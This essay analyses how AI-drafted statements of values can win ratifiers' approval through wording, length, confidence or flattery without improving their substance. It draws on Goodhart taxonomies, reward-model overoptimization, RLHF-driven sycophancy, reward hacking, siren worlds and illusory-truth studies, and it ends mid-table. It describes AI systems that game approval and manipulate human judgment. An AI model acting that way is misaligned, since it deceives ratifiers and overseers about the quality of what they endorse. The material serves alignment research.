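# How wording, length, confidence and flattery win approval for statements of values

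## Value statements, approval and quality

A value statement is a text that says what a person, a group or an AI system should care about or be guided by. Value statements appear in national constitutions, professional codes and the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of them. AI systems can now write them too, and in some designs the system drafts a statement that people then accept or reject. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements of common ground for small groups to vote on.

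The people who endorse or reject a draft are its ratifiers, and their approval is measured by a vote, a rating, or a choice between drafts. Designers care about approval because they hope it indicates the quality of a statement, which is roughly how well the statement captures what the ratifiers would stand by if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Approval may also depend on surface features, such as length or a confident tone, which can change without changing the commitments a text states. An AI system trying to raise approval may do so through surface features without improving quality, a failure called causal Goodhart.

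### Why designers would specify a process

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asks which goal engineers should choose if they could install any goal in a very capable AI system. He argues that they would almost certainly get it wrong if they tried to write it down directly. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Earlier generations held moral beliefs that now look appalling (cat-burning was a popular entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris), and the present generation is probably mistaken about some things too.

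Even the right ethical theory would leave many questions open. Hedonism, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, is one of the simplest ethical theories. A programmer implementing it would still have to decide how to weigh the intensity of a pleasure against its duration, whether pleasures and pains cancel out, and whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

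In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made a related complaint about people who propose a short list of moral principles for AI. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. A list of ten principles captures at most ten of them, and a system that followed it faithfully would violate the rest, for instance by restricting people's liberty to keep them from harm. Yudkowsky was more bothered that nobody who offered such a list had included a way out in case it was wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, add that a slight difference between what people say they want and what they really want grows as a system optimizes harder for what they said.

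The alternative is to specify a process that finds the values. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom bases the case for it on a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence would probably have more accurate beliefs than people on most topics, so people should defer to it where they can, including on what their own standards imply. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. He did not think the result solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first exact specification he knew of that did not obviously lead to a terrible outcome.

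Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the best-known version. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision, but there is an obvious sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls that want his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact Fred hates him, believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

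Under the proposal, when applied to everyone, an AI system finds out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. The system acts only where it can predict the answer and people's extrapolated wishes agree. Bostrom compares this to cooking, where cultures will never settle on a favourite dish but can all agree that food should not be poisonous. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference in 10 per cent of people may outweigh a weak and confused one in 60 per cent.

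### The final human check

In this scheme, the system models people, predicts what they would wish and acts on the prediction without a vote. People ratify the result only at the end, if at all. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", an unusually tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and returns 1 for go or 0 for stop. He was unsure whether a finished theory would require one. Bostrom lists ratification, along with goals, decision theory and epistemology, among the choices that any project building a superintelligence should be able to justify. The project has to decide whether people will review the system's plans before it carries them out, and by what procedure.

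A check is useful because the process may not do what its designers think it does, but the judge may also be wrong. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. He supposes that most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page that gives a later account of the proposal, uses ancient Greece instead. Greeks who looked at the output might override it because they were appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, while those who virtuously refused to look might miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. The single-bit veto is a compromise, since it lets the judge stop the process without letting anyone rewrite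 the result.

A one-bit answer limits what the judge can tell the machine, but not how the machine presents the plan, and the presentation is most of what people see when they must approve a text. Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps describe how much they can check. A conclusion is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, at medium distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance if the person would find it incomprehensible. Someone who reads a page and votes can test only the short-distance part and has to take the rest on trust.

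Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three attempts at a process whose results they could accept, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He warns strongly against sixteen attempts. According to Arbital, if a project went through a dozen attempts before one passed inspection, the one that passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

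An AI system can draft far more than a dozen value statements without showing most of them to anyone. Developers can score the drafts with a reward model, which predicts which response people will prefer, instead of asking people. The reward model learns from preference data, which are records of which of two or more AI responses people chose. A draft that reaches the ratifiers may therefore have scored higher than many others on a model's prediction of what they would prefer.

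### Three readings of quality

People can mean quite different things when they call one value statement better than another, and what an experimenter would have to measure depends on what they mean.

On the most modest reading, a good statement is faithful to what people value now. A researcher could test this by comparing the statement with separate evidence of what the ratifiers care about, such as interviews or their decisions in concrete cases. Approval alone is a poor substitute for that evidence. The researcher Joe Edelman, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, points out that a choice between two politicians or two brands of toothpaste reveals very little about how a person wants to live, because there are so few options. A choice between two drafts is limited in the same way. Fidelity also has an awkward consequence, since a faithful statement from a society that approves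 of slavery would include that approval.

Yudkowsky's proposal suggests a more demanding reading, on which a good statement captures what people would endorse after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking them over. On this reading, later approval is the measurement that counts. A researcher can give ratifiers information and time, ask them again, and see which statements gain or lose support. No study can follow reflection to its end, so the result is only evidence about the direction in which people would move. A capable system could also spoil that evidence. Demski and Garrabrant describe a human manipulation problem, in which a system that aims to satisfy people finds it easier to change them. Their example is a drug that makes people care about nothing except the drug. Its users would endorse it however often they were asked, so later approval is meaningful only if the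 drafting system did not steer the reflection.

A third possibility is that a good statement is one that is right, regardless of what anyone thinks of it now or later. Bostrom discusses a goal of this kind under the name of moral rightness. Its attraction is that it does not depend on whose wishes count, or on those wishes being decent. But it could be disastrous for the people who adopted it. If hedonism were true, a system that did what was right might convert everything within reach, including people, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. No vote, however large, could show that a statement is right in this sense. Researchers can check the factual claims that a statement relies on and look for contradictions between its clauses, but they can do little more without assuming a moral theory.

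Arbital and Bostrom disagree about how far apart the last two readings are. Arbital identifies what a person means by "right" with that person's extrapolated volition, which makes the two readings the same. Bostrom keeps them separate, saying that extrapolated volition might approximate what is right or might have no connection with ethics at all.

From here on, quality means what ratifiers would endorse if they were informed and had time to reflect. Experimenters can at least approach this standard, and it allows a statement to be better than its readers' first opinions, which is much of the reason to ask for help drafting one. Much of the evidence doesn't depend on this definition. If two texts state exactly the same commitments, they are equally faithful, correct and worthy of endorsement on reflection, leaving aside the value of clear wording. Any difference in approval between them must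 come from something else. A matched comparison tests two such texts that differ in one surface feature.

### One statement and four rewrites

Take a value statement about when an AI system should keep its word:

> An AI system should keep its promises to users. It may break a promise only if keeping it would cause serious harm to anyone, and it must then tell the user, in advance if possible, and explain why.

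The text makes four commitments. The system keeps its promises to users; serious harm to a person is the only exception; the user hears about any exception, beforehand if possible; and the user gets a reason. A plainer version keeps all four:

> An AI system should keep its promises to users unless doing so would seriously harm someone. In that case, it must tell the user that it is breaking the promise and why, beforehand if it can.

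So does a longer one:

> An AI system should keep its promises to users. It may break a promise only if keeping it would cause serious harm to the user or anyone else. It must then tell the user, in advance if possible, that it will not keep the promise, and explain why.

A more confident version changes only the tone:

> Without question, an AI system should keep the promises it makes to its users. It may break a promise only if keeping it would cause serious harm to someone, and it must then, beyond any doubt, tell the user, in advance where possible, and give its reason.

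The last version praises its readers:

> You have thought harder than most people about what it means to give your word, and you are too fair-minded to accept excuses. You will see that an AI system should keep its promises to its users. It may break a promise only if keeping it would seriously harm someone, and it must then tell the user, in advance if possible, and explain why.

Rewriting a value statement to change only its style takes some care. Dropping "if it can" from an instruction to "tell the user beforehand" would make the rule shorter but also stricter, and researchers who did this would be comparing two policies while believing they were comparing two styles.

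The flattering version is the least pure of the four because, besides the commitments about promises, it claims that its readers have thought harder than most people about giving their word and that they are too fair-minded to accept excuses. Those claims are true of some readers and false of others, and the first cannot be true of everyone. The plain and long versions contain only the commitments. The confident version falls in between, because "without question" suggests that the matter is settled, but that is a remark about the rule and not about the readers. A ratifier who votes for the flattering text may be agreeing with the rule, the compliment, or both.

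In a statement made on behalf of a group, "We are people who keep our word" is praise, but it also describes what the group values. If the description is accurate, it arguably belongs in the statement. An experiment on flattery therefore has to determine whether people approve of such a description because it is true or because it is pleasant.

### Whether clear wording is part of quality

Someone might object that the plainer rewrite is the better statement, because people have to live with a norm, and one they cannot follow is a poor norm, however wise. Users who understand the promise rule know what to rely on and can tell when a system has broken it. Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this view. In his sketch of a future he would like to live in, the background rules are understandable and few enough for people to learn them all in a reasonable time.

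The objection is right as far as it goes. Clear wording can earn approval by helping people to understand what they are approving, and a ratifier who prefers the plainer promise rule for that reason has made no mistake. But consider a rival rule:

> An AI system should keep its promises to users unless the company that runs it says otherwise.

This version is shorter than the original and at least as easy to follow, but it also lets the company cancel any promise for any reason without notifying the user. If ratifiers prefer it because it is easier to read, they will have picked a worse commitment over a better one. The objector can't defend that result as necessary for a usable norm, because the same system could also write a plain version of the better rule.

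If plain wording wins approval by helping people understand a rule, it should help the better rule more than the worse one, because it makes loopholes easier to see. An experimenter could write plain and clumsy versions of both rules, check that the ratifiers understood them, and see whether plain wording widened the gap in approval. An equal gain for both rules would be harder to interpret, since people can reasonably like any rule they find easy to follow. But if ratifiers who understood both rules preferred the plain version of the worse one to the clumsy version of the better one, the wording would explain the extra approval.

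## Why working to raise approval can leave quality unchanged

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For a statement of values, approval is the measure and quality is the goal. But the slogan covers several different failures, some much milder than others.

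### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each variant with basketball, where height is a rough guide to ability.

A coach who picks the tallest candidate will probably get a good player, but not as good as you'd expect from height alone, because other things matter too. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Approval also depends on accidents, such as who voted and what mood they were in, so the draft with the most votes was probably both good and lucky. The post calls this the most benign of the four Goodhart effects. The highest-scoring option is still the best bet, but people should expect it to be somewhat worse than its score.

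Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure is far outside the range in which anyone has observed it working. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, a two-page value statement may be better than a one-paragraph one because it covers more cases, but that is no reason to expect a 200-page statement to be good.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something that is merely correlated with the goal. The post imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. A drafter makes the same mistake if they notice that good value statements tend to be well written and so polish a bad one.

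Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own, such as a player who lies about his height to impress scouts. A company that wanted the right to cancel its promises could find out what ratifiers like and write its exception that way. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI system that developers reward for winning votes is in the same position as the breeders. If it polishes its drafts to win, Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the failure as adversarial, but the causal mechanism is the same as when a developer polishes them.

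### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart by where someone intervenes. One place is a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Suppose two school tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both, but a pupil's result on one test will then be a weaker guide to the other. With value statements, the shared cause might be the writer's care, which improves both the content of a draft and its prose. A project that trains all its writers to be careful will get better drafts. But once everyone is equally careful, good prose no longer shows who took care, and choosing the best-written draft helps less than it used to.

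A drafter can also raise approval by acting on an intermediate step that links it to quality. Ratifiers may vote for a good draft because they recognize their own views in it. A drafter can produce the same feeling by opening with "You told us in your interviews that fairness matters to you" and following it with any policy. Approval then rises without any change in quality, and the vote is no longer evidence of quality because the feeling of recognition no longer depends on how good the draft is.

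The crudest way to raise approval without improving quality is to manipulate the metric. For example, the organizers of a vote could count abstentions as approval.

Polishing a draft is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which an agent finds a neglected cause of a metric and changes it. Here the metric is approval. Polish is one of its several causes, but it is easy to overlook while nobody is deliberately changing it.

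Working to raise approval can leave quality unchanged even when no one is confused. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who has a correct model of wind speeds and builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. Similarly, a drafter may know that polish does not improve a statement but still polish it because polish wins votes.

### Finding a polished draft and making one

*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a test for the causal kind: it goes away when people look for a case in which the measure is already high, instead of making it high. A small model shows why. Suppose that every human draft has a quality Q and a polish S, and that both depend on the author's care C:

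Q = C + e₁

S = C + e₂

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects quality and polish, respectively. Let C, e₁ and e₂ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then Q and S each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share C. The best prediction of a draft's quality from its polish alone is therefore half its polish.

An editor who finds a draft with S = 2 in a pile should expect its quality to be 1, because polish is evidence of care. If the editor takes an average draft, with Q = 0, and rewrites it until S = 2, its quality is still 0, because the rewriting didn't change how much care went into the commitments. A ratifier who has learned from years of reading human drafts that polished ones tend to be careful will expect a quality of 1 from both, and will overestimate the second.

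Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, since most AI did not act in settings where the problem arises. A system that can rewrite its own drafts does act in such a setting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, recounts a case from Wahi (2026) in which one change to a system's prompt raised its score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had copied the right vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

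Choosing between drafts is much safer than rewriting them, even when polish carries no information about quality. Suppose approval is the sum of quality and polish, which are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Ratifiers pick the draft they like best out of 100. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so ratifiers who could see quality directly would gain 2.5 standard deviations of quality. Approval has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning draft's approval is about 3.5 points above average. Half of that comes from quality and half from polish, so the ratifiers gain about 1.8 standard deviations of quality, roughly 70 per cent of what they would gain if they could see quality directly.

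*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. When a score is the sum of a normally distributed goal and independent normal noise, the gain from selecting on the score is split between the two in proportion to their variances. Stronger selection therefore always increases the goal, but with diminishing returns. Choosing from 10,000 drafts instead of 100 raises the gain in quality only from 1.8 to 2.7.

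In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized against the smaller models. The results resembled those of using noisy comparisons to pick among independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the optimization effort or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. A system trained on few human choices therefore cannot reach a very good draft by selection, however many drafts it writes.

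When drafts compete for approval, polish affects which one wins only if some drafts are more polished than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with an error that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If all 100 drafts praised their readers equally, every draft's approval would rise and the same draft would win.

### Length, agreement and training

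Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better because being informative makes an answer both longer and better. A reward model trained on people's choices may learn to reward length, and a system optimized against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not measure this effect separately, but they mention other experiments in which optimized systems wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

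In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models were trained on its choices. As the researchers optimized answers against the smaller models, the gold model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise could not have caused the fall, and the researchers attribute most of it to the extremal kind of failure. They also note that their design leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what people want, which for value statements is the gap between approval and quality.

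Under the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the length example is a case of causal Goodhart only in some circumstances. If a system wrote 100 answers in its usual way and someone picked the longest, that answer would probably be more informative than average, because length and informativeness are still correlated. Length stops indicating informativeness when the system writes at length regardless of how much it has to say.

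Training blurs this distinction, because in an idealized form it is a kind of selection too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximizes reward while penalizing departures from the original system. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each possible response by a factor of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. It makes well-rewarded responses more common and adds no new ones. Their theorem gives the effect on any bounded property g of the responses:

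average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average on the right are both taken over the original system's responses. If a property correlates with high reward among those responses, training amplifies it.

Suppose half of a system's drafts flatter their readers, and flattery adds one point of reward. Training raises the share of flattering drafts from 50 to 73 per cent with β = 1, and to 88 per cent with β = 2. If only 1 per cent of the original drafts were flattering, the share would rise to 2.7 per cent at β = 1, because there would be few flattering drafts to amplify.

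The property g can also be quality. If quality has no covariance with e^(βr) among the drafts a system produces, training leaves average quality unchanged, however far the reward rises. Polish and quality are correlated in human drafts, but this helps only if they are also correlated in the system's drafts. They may not be, because a system that writes fluently about everything will do so whether or not its commitments are good.

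Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. When optimization is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Stronger optimization can increase agreement even when agreeing responses get a lower average reward, because a few of them with extremely high rewards come to dominate. Picking the best of N responses has a similar effect, but it depends on each response's rank rather than its reward.

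They then trace the reward gap to the people who supplied the preference data. If the reward model can fit those people's choices, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive. That average can be negative even when most comparisons favour agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, raters choose the agreeing response 55 per cent of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 99 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward model favours correction.

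The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. But when Shapira and colleagues picked the best of N real responses, the sign of the reward gap also predicted the direction of change. The public reward models they tested favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

### Why cheap features win

A drafter who wants approval can work on quality or on polish, and the two rarely cost the same. Let Q and S now stand for improvements to a first draft, and suppose that the drafter maximizes

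Q + 0.5S − 2Q² − 0.25S²

The first two terms are the approval gained. Ratifiers care twice as much about quality as about polish. The last two terms are the effort spent, which is eight times as high for quality as for the same amount of polish. The drafter keeps improving each until the effort of another small step equals the approval it gains, which happens at Q = 0.25 and S = 1. Quality then contributes 0.25 to approval and polish contributes 0.5, so two thirds of the gain comes from polish, even though ratifiers care about it less.

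In general, how much polish contributes relative to quality equals the square of the weight on polish times the ratio of the effort quality takes to the effort polish takes. Here that is 0.25 times 8, or 2, so polish contributes twice as much as quality.

Polish does not reduce quality in this example, because the drafter would choose Q = 0.25 even if ratifiers ignored polish. It can reduce quality when the drafter's effort is limited. Suppose the drafter has only 0.125 units of effort, exactly the amount needed for Q = 0.25. If ratifiers ignore polish, the drafter puts all of it into quality. If they give polish a weight of 0.5, the drafter's best choice is Q = 0.14 and S = 0.58. Approval rises from 0.25 to 0.43, while quality falls by about 40 per cent.

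In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a general theorem, adapting work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees with several tasks. In their model, an AI system divides a limited budget of effort among many aspects of quality, but its evaluators measure only some of them. The system puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects and, if all aspects are equally easy to improve, too much into those that evaluators overrate. Wang and Huang count length among the overrated aspects. "Too little" and "too much" are relative to the best possible use of the same budget, so the theorem doesn't imply that the system does worse than if it had never tried.

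Wang and Huang also remark that formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. The difference is probably larger for value statements. A drafter can make one smoother just by editing the text, but making it better requires finding out what the ratifiers care about and thinking through cases that nobody has mentioned yet.

The drafter in the example does some of both because each further improvement takes more effort than the last. If every unit of improvement took the same effort, the drafter would put all its effort into whichever won more approval. Researchers who study strategic classification, or how people respond when they know how an algorithm will judge them, often make that assumption. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) starts from the standard result for a single evaluation, which is that people game a test if gaming it takes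 less effort than real improvement.

Repeated evaluation encourages real improvement, because part of that improvement carries over to the next round, while gaming does not. In their model, a person never chooses to improve if (1 − βγ) times the effort of improving exceeds the effort of gaming, where β is the value placed on the next round relative to this one and γ is the share of an improvement that lasts. If both are 0.9, a person may still choose to improve when it takes up to about five times as much effort as gaming. A drafting system that faces the same ratifiers every year could reuse what it learned about them, so working on quality might be worthwhile, an incentive that a single vote does not offer.

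Rewarding polish can raise quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by whether a person's response to a test changes the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but they will gain no skill if good programmers just tend to contribute more. The paper also shows that a test based entirely on a feature with no effect on the desired quality can still produce improvement, provided that changing both together is easier than changing the feature alone.

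Polishing a statement of values could make it easier to improve its quality. For example, a drafter who tries to put a rule in plain words may notice that it has no answer to an obvious case. Adding 0.5QS to the drafter's objective represents this effect. Without a fixed budget, the drafter now chooses Q = 0.43 if ratifiers reward polish and Q = 0.29 if they don't. Plain wording might improve quality this way, but it is harder to see how complimenting the reader would.

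### When more optimization does harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to a goal as people select ever more strictly on a measure of it. They treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and show that the result depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative among the top candidates, but so slowly that it hardly matters. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless but harmless. The strong version occurs if the discrepancy follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not very rare. The goal then improves at first,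 but further optimization brings it back towards its starting level, because the top scores increasingly belong to candidates with huge errors.

They also estimate how selective people can safely be in the bad case. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

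These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If it isn't, optimizing can be worse than not optimizing at all, because the worst candidates may have the largest errors. In a simulated recommendation system, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of an algorithm and scored them with a measure that had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. The measure understated how far people's stated preferences drift towards what the system has already shown them. Showing ratifiers draft after draft could cause the same kind of drift.

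In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They find that the result for normal distributions remains benign if the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

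It is uncertain which case applies to real reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and found scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that extreme errors are rare. But they thought the errors were probably not independent of true value, which was one of the conditions for their reassuring theorems. Bounded rewards also prevent the catastrophe they describe. A vote share is bounded at 100 per cent, but a bad draft could still win nearly every vote.

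Picking the highest-scoring answer can also do harm without extreme errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each kind are normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, picking the highest-scoring of n answers helps at first as n grows, then hurts. The best wrong answer's score matches the best right answer's at roughly n = exp(d²/2s²), where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1, that takes about 3,000 answers if s = 0.25, but about 60 if s = 0.35. If bad value statements vary more in appeal than good ones, perhaps because their writers are freer to say whatever pleases, the number of drafts one can safely choose from depends heavily on how much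 more they vary.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a related argument with a thought experiment partly inspired by Christiano's proposal for indirect normativity. A malicious superintelligence designs future worlds for people to inspect and must faithfully build whichever one they approve, so it can do harm only through its choice of what to show them. It would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible things where they will not look. It would have plenty of room to hide them, because any set of inspection criteria is far simpler than a universe.

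Armstrong then considers the problem without a superintelligence. Siren worlds are still among the possible worlds, so an unlimited search for the world that inspectors like best could find one. It could also find a "marketing world", which need not hide anything terrible but is optimized to seem good and may be poor in every other way. Armstrong compares a world of happy people who do as they like with a world of puppets who can be made to act happy on command. The puppets will do better on any test of apparent happiness. Adding an automated check before the inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search will then find worlds that pass the check and also appeal to the inspector.

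Armstrong's remedy is to search fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no marketing world, but probably no good one either. People could instead take the first acceptable world they find, or consider only the worlds that could result from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million worlds. Armstrong expects that to be few enough to exclude marketing worlds, unless one of the decisions brings in an AI that is itself trying to please the inspectors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe, while an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the present.

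Unlike a whole world, a value statement is short enough for ratifiers to read in full. Anything bad would have to lie in the consequences of its wording, such as a pleasantly phrased clause that lets a company decide what counts as serious harm. Armstrong's conclusion also conflicts with the example of the 100 drafts, in which more drafts always meant better ones, because he expects looking good and being good to compete when selection for approval is extreme. On a page of fixed length they eventually do, because a sentence praising the readers takes up space that could have been used to state an exception. But the thought experiment doesn't show how many drafts a system can try before this matters.

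### The weight on polish

We cannot work out from theory how much weight ratifiers give to polish. The weights in the earlier examples, 1 for the 100 drafts and 0.5 for the example with costs, were made up. The table shows how the two results change with the weight when everything else stays the same.

| Weight on polish | Quality gained by picking the best of 100 drafts (standard deviations) | Share of the approval gain due to polish when a drafter rewrites |
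|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2.43 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 97% |

A weight of 0.25 hardly affects selection, which still achieves 97 per cent of the possible gain in quality. But when a drafter can rewrite the text, a third of the gain in approval comes from polish at the same weight. A bias that did little damage when people chose among human drafts could therefore matter a good deal once a machine writes and revises the drafts.

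The weight also need not be a single number. Ratifiers might like a longer text up to a point and then tire of it, or enjoy a compliment until they suspect its motive, when the weight on flattery would turn negative. A matched comparison can estimate the weight for one feature and one group of people, if they understand both texts equally well. An estimate for ease of reading is little help in estimating the weight on flattery, so each feature needs its own experiments.

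## Experiments on ease of reading, repetition and belief in factual claims

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. A drafter can raise it without changing a statement's commitments, by choosing clearer type or a familiar phrase. Psychologists have studied its effect on belief mostly with trivia, where they can pick facts that almost nobody knows, so that people have little besides the presentation to go on. Judging whether a trivia claim is true differs from endorsing a statement of values, but these experiments hold content fixed more strictly than most studies of values can.

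### What makes a text feel easy

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, list three sources of fluency. One is repetition. People identify a word faster if they have seen it before, even when it emerges slowly from behind a visual mask. Another is familiar structure. After studying strings of letters that follow hidden rules, people identify new strings faster if these follow the same rules. A text can therefore feel easy because it resembles earlier texts, even if it repeats none of them. The third is the text itself, including the contrast between letters and background, regular spelling, and coherent sentences.

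Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease of reading affects belief by changing only the colour of the letters. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" one at a time on a screen, some standing out strongly from the background and others less so, and asked whether each was true. People called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were in fact true. The comparison is almost perfectly matched because the words were the same.

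### The standard repetition experiment

Far more experiments have used repetition. In the first, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate forty plausible statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In each of two later sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones. This tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one is called the illusory truth effect.

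Most later experiments have two stages. Participants first read unfamiliar claims, often while doing a task such as rating how interesting each one is, so that they don't consider whether the claims are true. After a delay of minutes or weeks, they see the same claims mixed with new ones and rate how true each seems. Careful researchers rotate the claims, so that each is old for some participants and new for others. Any average difference in truth ratings between old and new claims must then come from the earlier exposure.

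### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for bias, they estimate that average ratings were 0.37 standard deviations higher for repeated claims than for new ones (g = 0.37, 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.44).

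If ratings follow a normal distribution, g = 0.37 means that about 64 per cent of the ratings of repeated claims are higher than the average rating of a new one. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Similarly, a claim that half of people would accept at first sight would be accepted by about 64 per cent of people who had seen it once before. That would be a large majority in a referendum, but voters usually know more about the question than these participants knew about the trivia.

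The true effect may be smaller than 0.37. Small studies in the collection tended to find larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing often went unpublished. The figure of 0.37 is corrected for this, but Ye and colleagues warn that the correction is less accurate when results vary as much as these do. They rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mainly because the researchers behind the others had not registered their plans in advance. But the low-risk studies did not find significantly different effects.

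The size of the effect depended mostly on what happened when people first encountered a claim. The table gives the average effect for each group of studies, not adjusted for other differences between the groups.

| Feature of the study | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
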